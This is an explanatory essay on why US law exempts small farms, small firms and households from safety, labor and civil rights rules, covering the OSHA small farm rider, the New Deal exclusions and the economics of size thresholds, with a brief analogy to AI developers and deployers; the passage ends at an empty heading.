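# Regulatory exemptions for farms, small businesses and households, and what they predict for AI oversight

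## What counts as an exemption for small users?

Many safety, labor and product laws are less strict with small users than with large ones. A small user is a person, household, farm or small firm that uses a hazardous product or technology, as opposed to the company that makes it. If a worker dies on the job at an American retail bakery with ten employees, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that sets and enforces workplace safety rules, may investigate the death, cite the owner for violations connected with it and impose penalties. If the worker dies at a dairy farm with ten employees, OSHA is not allowed to do any of this unless the farm has run a labor camp for seasonal workers in the past year. OSHA's *Enforcement Exemptions and Limitations under the Annual Appropriations Act* (2024), the agency's current instruction to its inspectors, has "Not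 Permitted" as the entry for a death on a small farm in its table of what inspectors may do.

Both employers have legal duties toward their workers. A farmer who ignored a safety rule broke it just as the baker did, but the law lets the agency respond differently to each. People call this arrangement an "exemption", but they also use the word for several quite different ones. The legislature's choice among them matters a good deal to an injured worker, because each leaves different laws in force.

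### Four legal forms

A scope exclusion puts a person or activity entirely outside a law. OSHA's regulations contain one for family labor. A farmer who employs even one outsider is an employer under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (the OSH Act), but members of the farmer's immediate family do not count as employees. A farm on which only a couple and their children work therefore has no employees or duties under the Act. If a tractor rolled over on the son, the farm would not have committed a federal safety violation. Other bodies of law (state law, private lawsuits, the general criminal law) still apply unless they have their own exclusions.

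A size threshold is a number of employees, an amount of revenue or, in some AI laws, a quantity of computing power below which a duty does not apply. Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* (2004) collects American examples. The Americans with Disabilities Act defines an employer as someone with 15 or more employees, so its employment rules do not apply to a firm with 14, though a state discrimination law with a lower threshold may. Other thresholds remove a single requirement. Employers with fewer than 20 employees are exempt from the federal duty to offer continuation coverage under a group health plan, but the rest of the benefits statute still applies to them. A threshold in the definition of "employer" works as a scope exclusion for everyone below it, so the two categories overlap, but they differ in practice because a growing firm can cross a threshold.

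An enforcement limit leaves the legal duty in place but stops the agency from inspecting or penalizing. The dairy farm is protected by a limit of this kind, the small farm rider. This clause in the yearly spending laws bars OSHA from spending money to enforce its rules on farms with 10 or fewer employees and no temporary labor camp. When a safety consultant asked whether the rules still apply to these farms, OSHA (2007) answered that they "do apply", and that the farms are exempt only from enforcement.

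The rider restricts how one agency may spend its federal money. Its wording does not stop a prosecutor from acting under state criminal law or an injured worker from suing where state law allows it, although the worker will not have an inspector's findings to use. The rider does partly limit state inspectors. Twenty-one states and Puerto Rico run their own OSHA-approved programs for private employers, and these programs may inspect small farms if they pay for the work themselves and can show that they used no federal funds. Hawaii instead applies the federal limits to its own inspectors through HIOSH's *Enforcement Exemptions and Limitations Under the Annual Appropriations Act* (2026), which reissues the federal instruction.

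Tiering gives small entities lighter duties instead of none. Bradford illustrates it with an imaginary rule on access for disabled people in new buildings. Large buildings must have accessible elevators, flashing alarm lights and Braille signs. Medium-sized buildings need only the lights and signs, and very small ones need only the signs, which are the cheapest of the three. Inspectors can still enforce the lighter duties, but the protection from the heavier ones is lost, so someone who cannot climb stairs gets little help from the rule in a building that doesn't need an elevator.

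### Measuring size

"Small" has no fixed meaning in law. In a 1981 survey that Bradford cites, the United States Regulatory Council found that regulators most often defined it by number of employees, operating revenue, assets or market share, and sometimes by deposits, number of shareholders or energy consumption. The Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal wage and hours law, uses revenue. As of 2004, its coverage of whole enterprises excluded businesses with a gross volume under $500,000 a year. Other limits apply to the size of a transaction. As of 2004, a company could sell up to $1 million of securities without registering the offering if it met certain other conditions.

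Bradford advises regulators to measure the quantity that a regulation's benefits depend on, such as hours worked for a minimum wage or the amount of pollutant discharged for a pollution rule. If that quantity is hard to measure, regulators can use a proxy that rises and falls with it, such as sales. The number of employees is a reasonable proxy for how many workers a hazard can reach, but a much worse one for the harm an employer can do to people outside the business.

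A size limit also depends on whether it counts the employees of an establishment or of a firm. An establishment is a single work site, and a firm is the business that owns one or more of them. A chain of twenty shops with eight employees each is not a small firm, even though each shop is a small establishment. Congress wrote OSHA's limits in terms of the employer, or the person engaged in farming, which suggests counting employees across the whole firm.

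Even a simple headcount depends on who is counted. OSHA defines a small farm only by its number of employees, so a farm with any acreage or amount of machinery can qualify. The farmer's parents, spouse and children do not count, and ordinarily neither do step- and foster relatives of the same degree. Siblings and cousins usually do count, even if they live in the farmer's house. A farmer who works with a spouse, two grown children, a parent and ten hired hands therefore has ten employees under this rule. Foreign workers on H-2A visas, which are for temporary farm labor in the United States, count like other employees.

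OSHA counts a farm's peak number of employees over the previous 12 months, not the average. One harvest week with eleven employees opens the farm to inspection for a year, which gives a farmer near the limit a reason to stop hiring at ten. Bradford lists such strategic behavior among the drawbacks of any exemption, along with the work of policing who is exempt.

### OSHA's two spending-law limits

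Congress funds OSHA for a year or less at a time and can attach conditions, called riders, to the money. Two riders protect employers with 10 or fewer employees, one for farms and one for businesses in industries with low injury rates. OSHA dates the small farm rider to 1976.

A farm qualifies for it by meeting three conditions together:

- Its primary business is farming, by the government's industry codes. These take in crops, livestock and fish farming, and also some services to farms, such as contractors who supply labor crews.
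- It has 10 or fewer employees now and has had no more than 10 at any time in the previous 12 months, counting back from the inspector's opening conference with the employer.
- It has no active temporary labor camp and has had none in those 12 months.

A temporary labor camp is housing that an employer provides for seasonal or temporary employees and that they must accept, by company policy or practice, as a condition of the job. "Temporary" refers to the employment, so the building can be permanent, and it can stand off the farm. OSHA can therefore enforce its rules on a farm with three hired hands and a compulsory bunkhouse, but not on a farm with ten hired hands and no bunkhouse. Another part of the Labor Department, the Wage and Hour Division, handles most of the oversight of the bunkhouse itself, and its powers under the migrant worker and H-2A laws do not depend on the rider.

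The exemption covers only farming and the activities that go with it. OSHA's answers to common questions, which HIOSH reprints in full, give examples. A small farm remains exempt if it stores, dries and sells its own grain, or grinds it for its own animals. If it stores and sells other farms' grain, OSHA can inspect the grain operation. If an orchard presses its own apples into cider, OSHA can inspect the pressing operation, but the orchard work remains exempt.

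The rider bars almost all OSHA activity on a farm that qualifies. OSHA may not spend money to "prescribe, issue, administer, or enforce" any rule that applies to the farm, and OSHA interprets this as also barring it from giving the farmer safety advice or training. An inspector who discovers on arrival that a farm is exempt must stop and leave as soon as possible.

Under the other rider, an employer outside farming qualifies if it passes the same headcount test over the same 12 months and its industry has a below-average rate of injuries and illnesses that led to days away from work, restricted duties or a job transfer. The OSHA list for 2026, dated February, uses rates for 2024, when the national private-sector average was 1.4 cases per 100 full-time workers.

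Two features of this test weaken the label "low-hazard". It is relative, so a general fall in injuries does not shorten the list. It also leaves out the fatality rate (deaths per 100,000 workers per year), and the 2026 list includes logging, oil and gas drilling, petroleum refineries and explosives manufacturing as well as bookstores and tax preparers. Farms do not have to pass the test. Corn, wheat and soybean growing are on the list, but dairy, cattle, poultry, fruit and vegetable farming are not, so the dairy farm in the opening example would fail if it had to qualify the way the bakery does.

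The low-hazard rider also has exceptions, and these are the reason the bakery death gets an investigation. The table follows the current OSHA instruction.

| Event or activity | Small farm without a labor camp | Other small employer in a low-hazard industry |
|---|---|---|
| Routine safety inspection | No | No |
| Routine health inspection (toxic exposures, for example) | No | Yes |
| Safety complaint from a current employee | No | Yes, but penalties only for willful violations or failure to correct |
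| Imminent danger | No | Yes |
| Death of one employee, or hospitalization of two or more | No | Yes, for violations related to the event |
| One hospitalization, amputation or lost eye | No | No, unless another exception applies |
| Complaint of retaliation under the OSH Act | No | Yes |
| Advice, training and surveys | No | Yes |

A death on a small corn farm without a labor camp does not let OSHA inspect under these exceptions, even though corn farms are also in a low-hazard industry. OSHA's *Exemptions and Limitations Under the Current Appropriations Act* (1993) reprints the spending law of the time, which sets out the low-hazard rider and its exceptions and then says that none of it applies to small farms without a labor camp. Those farms are covered only by their own rider, which has no exceptions.

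The agency can change how it interprets the exceptions without changing their wording. In 1993, an inspector visiting a small low-hazard employer after a death could cite every apparent violation on the site, whether or not it was related to the accident. Under the 2024 instruction, the inspector may cite only related violations, although the exception for fatal accidents is worded as it was in 1993.

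All employers under the OSH Act, whatever their exemptions, must tell OSHA about a work-related death, hospitalization, amputation or lost eye. The rules still apply to small farms, so a farmer must report a death that the agency may not then investigate. A small machine shop in a listed industry is in a similar position if one worker loses a hand.

Both riders expire with the spending law that contains them, so Congress has to keep renewing them. AIHA's *NIOSH, Other OEHS Agencies Funded for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports that the House passed OSHA's funding for that year on February 3. Smith's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026) reports that Congress has since passed a stopgap funding the government through December 11, 2026. OSHA treats stopgap laws as appropriations acts for this purpose, so a missed budget deadline does not by itself allow it to resume inspecting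 small farms.

### Makers and users

Upstream regulation places safety duties on the maker or supplier so that users need less supervision. For example, a rule that every tractor must leave the factory with a protective frame would make tractors safer even on farms that OSHA cannot inspect. This approach suits hazards that the maker can design out, but it does less when a farmer removes the frame.

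AI law makes the same division, and some of it already exempts individuals and small firms. A developer builds an AI model or system and supplies it to others; European Union law calls this a "provider". A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. A ten-person accounting firm that uses a large company's model for client work is a deployer, in roughly the same position as the farm with its tractor. Developers vary in how much control they keep over a model after supplying it. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own or rented machines, may never learn who uses it.

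When lawmakers exempt small users from a safety rule or from its enforcement, what happens to the people exposed to the hazard, and what makes the exemption last or end? If AI oversight follows the same pattern, can duties on developers substitute for direct supervision of small users?

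## Why were farms, small firms and households exempted?

Congress began leaving farms and households out of labor law more than thirty years before it created OSHA. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a national minimum wage and limited working hours, but farm workers got neither protection. Linder (1987), in *Farm Workers and the Fair Labor Standards Act*, found that the farm exclusion was already in the bill that President Franklin Roosevelt's administration drafted and sent to Congress in May 1937. The Act excluded cooks and cleaners in private homes less explicitly, by covering only people engaged in commerce or in producing goods for commerce, which housework was not considered to be.

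The legislators who passed these provisions said little about their reasons, and historians still disagree about them. Some see a concession to Southern members of Congress who wanted to keep Black labor cheap and dependent. Others point to farm lobbying and to the difficulty of enforcing any rule on millions of scattered employers. The reason affects how long an exemption is likely to last. An exemption made for administrative reasons loses its justification once officials solve the administrative problem, but employers will defend an exemption as long as it keeps their labor cheap.

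### The New Deal exclusions

Perea argues in *The Echoes of Slavery* that the exemptions for farm and domestic work had racial motives. In the 1930s Southerners chaired more than half of the committees in Congress, and Roosevelt needed their votes for the New Deal, his program of relief and economic reform. Southern agriculture depended on Black tenants and laborers, whom landowners kept in debt by selling them supplies on credit at inflated prices. A federal minimum wage would have given these workers a way out of that debt. Northern members could not easily vote for an openly racial exclusion, but an occupational one had much the same effect, because about 65 percent of Black workers had farm or domestic jobs. The political scientist Ira Katznelson brought this argument to a wide readership. A review of his work in The American Prospect repeated his phrase "pragmatic forgetfulness" to describe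 what the bargain with Southerners required of Roosevelt and Northern liberals.

The debates of 1937 support part of this. Representative J. Mark Wilcox of Florida objected that a federal wage law would put Black and white workers "on the same basis", which he said would not work in the South. Martin Dies of Texas said much the same. But the bill Wilcox was attacking already excluded farm workers, so his complaint must have been about Florida's other employers. His speech is therefore better evidence of why Southern members disliked federal wage rules than of why the drafters had left out farms. A history cited in *Outside the Law* (Palmer 1995) found that half of the Southern Democrats in the Senate opposed the bill in 1937, even with the farm exclusion.

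Gardner Jackson, who chaired a national committee on rural planning, came closest to explaining the exclusion. He told the 1937 hearings that New Deal laws left out farm workers because including them "would have spelled death of the legislation in Congress". His claim is about votes, and it would fit opposition from a farm lobby as well as from a Southern bloc.

Linder's figures show which farmers gained from the exemption, and this narrows the possible reasons for it. In 1935 only one American farm in seven hired any labor, and fewer than one in a hundred hired four or more workers. About 80 percent of the farms with ten or more hired workers were in the eleven states of the former Confederacy and in California, Arizona and New Mexico. In July 1937 a day's farm work without board paid 80 cents in South Carolina and $3.15 in Connecticut, so a minimum wage would have cost a Connecticut farmer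 little or nothing.

Congress could have spared family farms without exempting large ones by using a size threshold. The original bill exempted employers with fewer than a fixed number of workers, and senators discussed setting the number at three, five or eight before they dropped the idea. They kept the exclusion for farms of every size, which helped small farmers with one hired hand but was far more valuable to the plantations and big California growers, most of whose workers were not white.

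The evidence for administrative difficulty comes mainly from a different law, the Social Security Act of 1935, which originally left the same two groups, farm and domestic workers, out of old-age pensions. DeWitt (2010), a historian at the Social Security Administration writing about his own agency's founding, traces that decision in *The Decision to Exclude Agricultural and Domestic Workers*. The planning staff proposed leaving them out because their employers were scattered, often kept no accounts and paid partly in room and board. Roosevelt's cabinet committee overruled the staff, and the bill sent to Congress in January 1935 covered both groups. In February the Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, surprised his colleagues by asking the House Ways and Means Committee to take them out again. His tax collectors doubted that they could enforce the payroll tax.

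The committee agreed to Morgenthau's proposal almost without dissent. Only 4 of its 18 members came from the South, and none of the four spoke about the proposal when he made it. Charles Houston of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, compared the bill to a sieve with holes just big enough for most Black workers to fall through. But he conceded that enforcing the tax on farm, domestic and casual workers would use up nearly all the money it raised.

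DeWitt also correctly notes that 74 percent of the workers in the two excluded occupations were white. This settles little, because the exclusion applied to 27 percent of all white workers and 65 percent of all Black workers.

Stamps were another possible way to collect the tax. Edwin Witte, who directed the planning staff, told the House committee that covering domestic servants would probably require "a stamp system". The Social Security Administration's *Statements Giving Reasons Why Certain Groups Were Excluded From Social Security Act* reprints his testimony. Britain already used such a system, in which employers bought stamps and pasted them into each worker's book. Some historians conclude that the difficulty of collecting the tax was an excuse for the exclusions. DeWitt argues more convincingly that the planners had studied stamps in 1934 and found them open to fraud and bad at handling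 part-time work. Congress left the option in the law anyway, and the Treasury turned it down in 1936.

The administrative explanation fits less well with Congress's decision to cover small shops, which were also scattered and kept few accounts. Frances Perkins, the labor secretary, recalled that Morgenthau also asked the committee to leave out establishments with fewer than ten employees, but Congress put no such limit on the pension program. It made the same choice that year in the National Labor Relations Act, which protects union organizing. As Perea recounts, the Senate committee gave "administrative reasons" for excluding farm and domestic workers but decided to cover very small employers, reasoning that workers should not lose their rights "because of the size of the plant".

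Farm lobbying helps explain the difference. Farmers did not want to pay the tax, and the American Farm Bureau, their largest lobby, opposed coverage until 1954. In 1939 Arthur Altmeyer, who ran the pension program, pressed Robert Doughton, the chairman of the Ways and Means Committee, to cover farm workers. Doughton replied that he would consider it when "the first farmer with manure on his shoes" came and asked, so he was waiting for a request from employers rather than from the workers who would have drawn the pensions.

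By 1938 Congress had also made a habit of leaving out farms. *Delineating Agriculture and Industry* (Rader, 2023) traces this to 1933, when Congress passed a recovery law for industry with wage and hour codes and a separate one for agriculture without them. Farm interests of all sizes wanted this, and the American Federation of Labor, the main union body, did not push for farm workers. Senator Hugo Black, who sponsored the 1938 Act, told the Senate that its definition of agriculture came partly from earlier laws.

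Rader offers this as a fuller explanation than Southern racism alone, but the two are hard to separate. Linder describes how the owners of cotton gins, which are factories, fought in 1933 and 1934 to have their workers classed as agricultural. Many of those workers were Black field hands, and the owners argued that if the gins paid them more, they would ask for the same pay in the fields. The owners won, as did the citrus industry, which had about 200,000 workers, most of them not white.

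The reason therefore seems to differ from law to law. For Social Security, officials cited tax collection, and that was probably their main reason. A minimum wage doesn't require collecting a tax, and the record of the 1938 Act contains little administrative argument for leaving out farms. It does show that a group of legislators with enough votes to endanger the bill openly defended a racial wage system. Congress also knew how the exemptions would affect workers, because John P. Davis of the National Negro Congress told the 1937 hearings that farm and domestic workers, the bulk of Black labor, had gained nothing from the earlier laws and would gain nothing from this one.

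### The small farm rider

The OSH Act of 1970 covered farms from the start, and Congress added the small farm rider six years later. *Agricultural Employment Law and Policy* (Pederson and Dahl, 1981) shows that OSHA inspected very few farms in between. According to testimony at Senate hearings in 1974, only 278 of OSHA's 72,000 inspections had involved agriculture, or about one in 260. Inspectors had cited 292,000 violations, of which 298 were agricultural. Few farmers can have met an inspector, so the backlash was probably more about what OSHA might do next.

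OSHA was writing rules for an industry with little experience of them, and it often wrote them badly. In 1973 it used emergency powers to restrict when workers could go back into fields sprayed with certain pesticides. Florida peach growers sued, and a federal appeals court struck the restrictions down. The rules on housing for seasonal workers were worse. A Minnesota farmer could face six sets of standards for the same bunkhouse, and some of them conflicted, including two from the same federal department. OSHA then required protective frames on most new farm tractors and guards on new farm machinery, starting with equipment built in late October 1976, the same year Congress passed the rider.

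Supporters of special treatment cited the burden of compliance and paperwork, and some predicted that small farmers would stop hiring. Opponents replied that a small farm is as dangerous to work on as a large one. The farm rider apparently took its limit of ten employees from the spending laws for fiscal 1975 and 1976, in which Congress had exempted employers of that size, in any industry, from most of OSHA's recordkeeping. Nobody seems to have derived the limit from injury data.

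The compliance burden explains why small employers wanted relief, but not why farms got so much more of it than anyone else. Federal regulations are as hard to follow for a machine shop with ten workers as for a dairy farm of the same size. The rider also gives no relief to farms with labor camps, though the rules for those camps were the most tangled that Pederson and Dahl describe.

Defenders of special rules for agriculture also argue that farms supply the nation with safe and affordable food, and that farming is inherently risky because of weather and pests, according to the workplace safety magazine ISHN. These are reasons to help farmers financially, for example through crop insurance, but they have no bearing on whether a worker needs a guard on an auger. They also don't justify exempting farms by size, since a drought is just as bad for a farm with eleven employees.

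Political power is the remaining explanation after these others fall short. This is an argument by elimination, and a speech or a lobbyist's memo from 1976 would be better evidence. But it fits Congress's choice of a rider on a spending bill, which can pass without changes to the safety law itself. When Congress did pass a permanent bill in 1978 to ease penalties and recordkeeping, the bill contained no blanket exemption for farms, and President Jimmy Carter still vetoed it. The small farm rider needed no permanent law, and Hall (2014) notes that every OSHA spending bill since 1976 had included it.

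### Thresholds for small firms

The employee thresholds in civil rights law date from the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination in employment. The ban applied at first to employers with 100 or more workers and, after three years, to those with 25 or more. Congress lowered the threshold to 15 in 1972 and later used the same threshold in the Americans with Disabilities Act.

In 1964, supporters of a threshold argued that a small firm has no personnel department and that a single lawsuit can ruin it. They also argued that hiring in a small firm is personal. Senator Norris Cotton of New Hampshire, who wanted a much higher threshold, said that a small businessman choosing an employee is close to choosing a partner, which he compared to choosing a wife. The Supreme Court settled on an economic reading in *Clackamas Gastroenterology Associates v. Wells* (2003), a disability case,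 saying that the threshold makes it easier for small firms to enter a market and compete.

Cost is a weaker argument than it looks for exempting small firms from employment discrimination law. An employer can stop rejecting Black applicants without buying anything. The expense comes from keeping records and defending against claims, including mistaken ones, and Congress could have reduced it by capping damages for small firms, as it did for some kinds of damages in 1991. A complete exemption protects firms that discriminate as well as firms that fear groundless lawsuits.

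The argument is much stronger for family leave. The Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993 requires employers to hold a worker's job open for up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave, for instance after a birth. In an office of five people, one absence removes a fifth of the staff. Congress limited the right to workers whose employer has at least 50 employees within 75 miles of their worksite. The distance matters because an employer can't easily cover an absence in Ohio with someone from Oregon. Of all the thresholds discussed here, this one is most closely tied to the burden it is supposed to relieve.

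The Regulatory Flexibility Act, which Carter signed in September 1980, turned the concern about cost into a procedure. It exempts nobody directly. The House Committee on Small Business' *Regulatory Flexibility Act (RFA) Report* (2024) sets out the steps:

- The agency decides whether a proposed rule would have a "significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities". If it certifies that the rule would not, and gives a factual basis, it can skip the rest.
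- Otherwise it publishes an analysis of the rule's cost to small entities, along with alternatives that would cost them less. Exempting some of them is one such alternative.
- When it issues the final rule, it publishes a second analysis that responds to comments, including those of the government's own advocate for small business.

A 1996 amendment let small entities challenge an agency's compliance in court. It also required OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency to consult representatives of affected small businesses through a review panel before proposing a rule that would heavily burden those businesses. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau must now do so too.

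The agency must consider cheaper alternatives but doesn't have to choose one. The committee's Republican majority staff complained that agencies often avoid even the analysis. They listed at least 12 rules between 2020 and May 2024 that six agencies had, in the staff's view, wrongly certified as harmless to small entities. Their report is partisan and focuses mainly on what rules cost businesses. The Act also favors small employers, giving them an early hearing on a safety rule without creating a matching panel for their workers.

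### Mrs. Murphy and the private home

When senators debated in 1963 and 1964 whether hotels and lodging houses could turn guests away because of race, they argued about Mrs. Murphy, an imaginary widow who let rooms in her own house. The Civil Rights Act exempted lodgings with no more than five rooms for rent if the owner lives there. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 has a similar exemption for owner-occupied buildings with up to four households, and people call both the "Mrs. Murphy" exemption.

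Compliance would have cost Mrs. Murphy nothing, and she loses rent when a room is vacant. Her defenders argued instead that the government should not decide who shares her stairs and kitchen. That argument fits a boarding house better than a building with four separate apartments, where the owner and tenants may share only a wall. The exemption probably also helped to win votes.

The Mrs. Murphy exemption was also narrower than it sounds. The owner still could not advertise a racial preference. Two months after the Fair Housing Act became law, the Supreme Court held in *Jones v. Alfred H. Mayer Co.* that an 1866 civil rights law bans racial discrimination in all sales and rentals of property, with no exception for owners like Mrs. Murphy. These owners may still turn away a tenant because of religion without breaking federal law, although many states forbid it.

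The same respect for the home makes legislators reluctant to send safety inspectors into houses, though the Constitution allows such visits. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that a housing inspector needs a warrant if the resident refuses entry, but it let judges issue one on general grounds, such as the age and condition of buildings in the area. The Court gave businesses similar protection against OSHA inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). Legislators who keep inspectors out of homes altogether go further than the Constitution requires, so they need other reasons for doing so.

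There are some good reasons to exempt households. An inspector who comes to look at the wiring also sees the medicine cabinet, the letters on the table and who is sleeping in which room, whereas a shop owner has already let customers and staff into most of the places an inspector would look. Exemption also protects autonomy. A man who climbs a bad ladder to clean his own gutters is mostly risking his own safety, and many people think that this is his business. Exemption also limits the power of officials. Almost every house would fail some item on a detailed safety code, so an official who could enforce the code anywhere could choose whom to harass.

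These reasons are weaker when somebody else bears the risk, such as a child who didn't choose the ladder. A private home is also a housekeeper's workplace, and protecting the employer's privacy leaves the housekeeper less protected. Yet OSHA's policy is not to apply the OSH Act to people who hire someone for ordinary housework or child care in their own homes. Palmer mentions the historian Vivien Hart's suggestion that lawmakers thought about family farms in the same way and treated the hired hand as part of a private household. This conjecture would help explain why farms and homes so often appear together in the laws of the 1930s, but it doesn't fit a cotton plantation with a hundred pickers.

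Privacy is hard to separate from enforcement cost, because a duty that nobody can check is easy to ignore. After Congress brought domestic workers into Social Security in the 1950s, many households didn't pay the tax, as Morgenthau had warned in 1935. According to DeWitt, tax officials estimated in 1993 that only about 500,000 of the "several million" people who employed household help were complying.

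### Which motive fits which exemption

Compliance cost fits the family leave threshold best, and reducing it is the stated purpose of the Regulatory Flexibility Act. Some of the civil rights thresholds reflect both compliance cost and a belief that a small employer's choice of staff is a personal matter. Enforcement cost fits the Social Security exclusion, which the tax collectors requested. Respect for home and family fits the boarding-house version of the Mrs. Murphy exemption and the absence of safety inspections in private houses.

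Political power fits as an explanation for the two big farm exemptions, the one in the 1938 Act and the 1976 small farm rider, because in both cases Congress was willing to regulate other employers who were just as small or just as hard to reach. The motives may have differed. Southern members openly defended racial wage differences in 1937, but similar evidence is lacking for 1976, so we can't assume the later law had the same motive.

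Indifference to the excluded workers is harder to identify as a reason, because nobody offers it as one. Legislators showed it when they set aside what they had heard, for example when Houston and Davis told them which workers would be left out. The small farm rider shows it too, because a Congress worried only about the cost to farmers could have banned fines and routine inspections and still let OSHA give advice and investigate deaths.

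## When does exempting small firms make economic sense?

An exemption that Congress passed for bad reasons can still be a good idea. The small farm rider's limit of ten employees was apparently not based on injury data, but it could be roughly right by luck. To check whether an exemption makes sense, Bradford, a law professor, assumes that a rule does more good than harm when every firm must follow it, then works out whether exempting the smallest firms would increase the net benefit.

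### The break-even size

Some of the cost of following a rule is the same for every firm. Someone at each firm has to learn that the rule exists, work out what it requires and design a form for the records. In one of Bradford's examples, a factory that must fit a scrubber to its smokestack pays the same to install it however much smoke goes through. Other costs, such as training, rise with the number of workers. The rule's benefits also rise with the size of the firm, but they start from zero, because a rule that protects workers has no benefit in a firm without workers.

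Call the fixed cost F, the extra cost per worker a, and the benefit per worker b. A firm with n workers then costs F + an to regulate and yields a benefit of bn. Regulating it is a net loss when F + an is greater than bn, which is the same as saying that

n < F / (b − a)

Suppose a rule makes every workshop guard its machines, write a safety plan and keep records. In this invented example, the rule costs $3,000 per firm plus $200 per worker each year, and prevents injuries that would cost $500 per worker. Its benefits equal its costs at a firm with 3,000 / (500 − 200), or ten, workers.

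| Workers | Cost of the rule | Benefit | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $3,800 | $2,000 | −$1,800 |
| 10 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| 20 | $7,000 | $10,000 | +$3,000 |
| 40 | $11,000 | $20,000 | +$9,000 |

The workshop with 20 workers pays $350 per worker to comply, and the one with 40 pays $275. Both should follow the rule, because it prevents $500 of harm per worker in each. The difference in cost is not a reason for an exemption, though small business groups often cite such differences as one.

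The break-even size rises and falls with the fixed cost. If the government wrote a standard safety plan that any workshop could copy, and this halved the fixed cost, the break-even size would fall from ten workers to five. Private companies sometimes lower fixed costs too, for example by selling small employers ready-made pension plans. The small farm rider does the opposite by blocking advice from OSHA, which would be one of the cheapest ways to make a rule affordable for exempt farms.

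The cost of policing an exemption also lowers the break-even size. If policing cost $600 a year for each exempt workshop, an exemption would be worthwhile only for workshops with fewer than eight workers, and if it cost more than $3,000, no exemption would be worthwhile.

### If small firms do more harm

Richard Pierce, another law professor, argued in 1998 that small firms should get no special treatment. As Bradford recounts the argument, small firms cause more than their share of the harm that regulation is supposed to prevent. Pierce conceded that exemptions explain some of this but thought small firms would do disproportionate harm even without them. Linder has similarly complained that the minimum wage exempts some of the employers most likely to pay below it.

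If the rule in the workshop example prevented $800 of harm per worker in small workshops instead of $500, the break-even size would fall from ten workers to five. Pierce went further, arguing that a rule should apply to everyone if its benefits exceed its costs and should not exist if they don't. Bradford answers that a good rule with an exemption may be better than the same rule without one. With a fixed cost of $3,000, the rule would have to prevent more than $3,200 of harm per worker to be worth applying to a workshop with one employee.

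Bradford's logic is stronger, but the reply doesn't justify any existing exemption. It shows only that some firms are too small to be worth regulating, and these might be firms with one or two workers. How many other firms are too small depends on Pierce's factual claim. Checking that claim for workplace safety means comparing fatality rates by employer size.

Some evidence on pollution supports Pierce. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, mentions China's decision to close small businesses that produced far more than their share of water pollution. He also cites US research in which a shift of production to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, seems to have made the air worse. Light regulation may have caused much of this, so these cases don't show that small firms are dirtier by nature, but they still weaken the case for exempting small polluters.

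### If the harm falls on outsiders

Suppose a workshop with two employees cleans metal parts with solvent, and the rule would also prevent $4,000 a year of damage to the neighbors' wells. The benefit is now $5,000 and the cost is $3,400, so the rule is worth applying even though the workshop has only a fifth of the break-even number of workers.

When a firm harms outsiders, exempting it can also leave society worse off even if compliance would cost more than the damage it prevents, because without the exemption the firm might close. Consider a firm that makes a profit of $2,000 a year and does $5,000 of damage to its neighbors. Compliance would cost $6,000 and reduce the damage by only $500, so the owner would close the firm instead. Society would lose the $2,000 profit but avoid all $5,000 of the damage, a net gain of $3,000.

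Bradford accepts this point. The formula should use the cost of the firm's cheapest response, which may be to close or merge. In one of his examples, five identical firms would each pay 100 to comply with a rule that yields a benefit of 90 at each firm, which seems to justify an exemption. But if the five could merge at a cost of 50, and the merged firm could comply for 350, the total cost would be 400 and the total benefit 450. The rule should therefore apply to them, and the small firms should merge.

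Kaplow builds a fuller model in which firms differ in efficiency and choose how much to produce. A firm that doesn't pay for the damage it does will produce too much, and the cost of compliance discourages some of that production. Exempting no firms can therefore be best, however expensive the rule is to follow. Kaplow doesn't estimate how often this happens, but the possibility means that high compliance costs alone don't justify an exemption.

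### If one small firm can cause a disaster

Bradford's model also assumes that a small firm can do only a small amount of harm. That is reasonable for wages and most injuries, but not for a firm with five employees that stores explosives. Suppose the firm has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that does $100 million of damage, which is an expected loss of $10,000 a year. If the rule halves that chance, it saves $5,000 a year on top of the $2,500 from ordinary injuries, and it costs $4,000. The firm should therefore follow the rule, even though it has only half the break-even number of workers.

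The owner has little reason to take these precautions voluntarily. If the firm is worth $1 million, it can pay for at most 1 percent of the damage, and its neighbors will bear the rest. Kaplow points out that fines and lawsuits work badly against firms that can't pay, and that economists usually give this as a reason to regulate in advance. Yet exemptions often cover the firms least able to pay.

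A better threshold for this hazard would be the quantity of explosives on the site. The number of employees is a very poor guide to the danger, as it would be to the damage one person might do with a powerful AI model. Someone would still have to estimate the chance of a disaster, and a small firm's own safety record won't help much, because a firm with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster will almost certainly have a clean record.

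### Lighter duties instead of none

Tiering, which gives small firms a lighter version of the rule, often does better than either the full rule or an exemption. Suppose the government let small workshops skip the written plan and most of the records but still made them guard their machines. This lighter version costs $400 per firm plus $100 per worker, and prevents $300 of harm per worker. The table compares the net benefit of the full and lighter versions. An exemption would have a net benefit of zero.

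| Workers | Full rule | Lighter rule | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$2,700 | −$200 | Exemption |
| 4 | −$1,800 | +$400 | Lighter rule |
| 8 | −$600 | +$1,200 | Lighter rule |
| 20 | +$3,000 | +$3,600 | Lighter rule |
| 40 | +$9,000 | +$7,600 | Full rule |

The lighter rule breaks even at two workers and remains the best choice up to 26. A simple exemption for workshops with fewer than ten workers would lose the benefit of guards in most of them and put workshops with 10 to 25 workers under a heavier rule than they need. Tiering makes the exempt group much smaller, but, as Bradford notes, there is still a case for a full exemption because even the lightest duty has some fixed cost.

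This works because the guard is cheap and prevents most of the harm. If nearly all the benefit came from the expensive part of the rule, a lighter version would achieve little. *Regulation and small business*, an article by Douglas and Land Pejoska for the Australian Treasury, concluded that tiering also leaves firms with a reason not to grow. In the example, a workshop's yearly compliance bill would rise from $2,900 to $8,200 when it hired its 26th worker.

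### How much do small firms pay?

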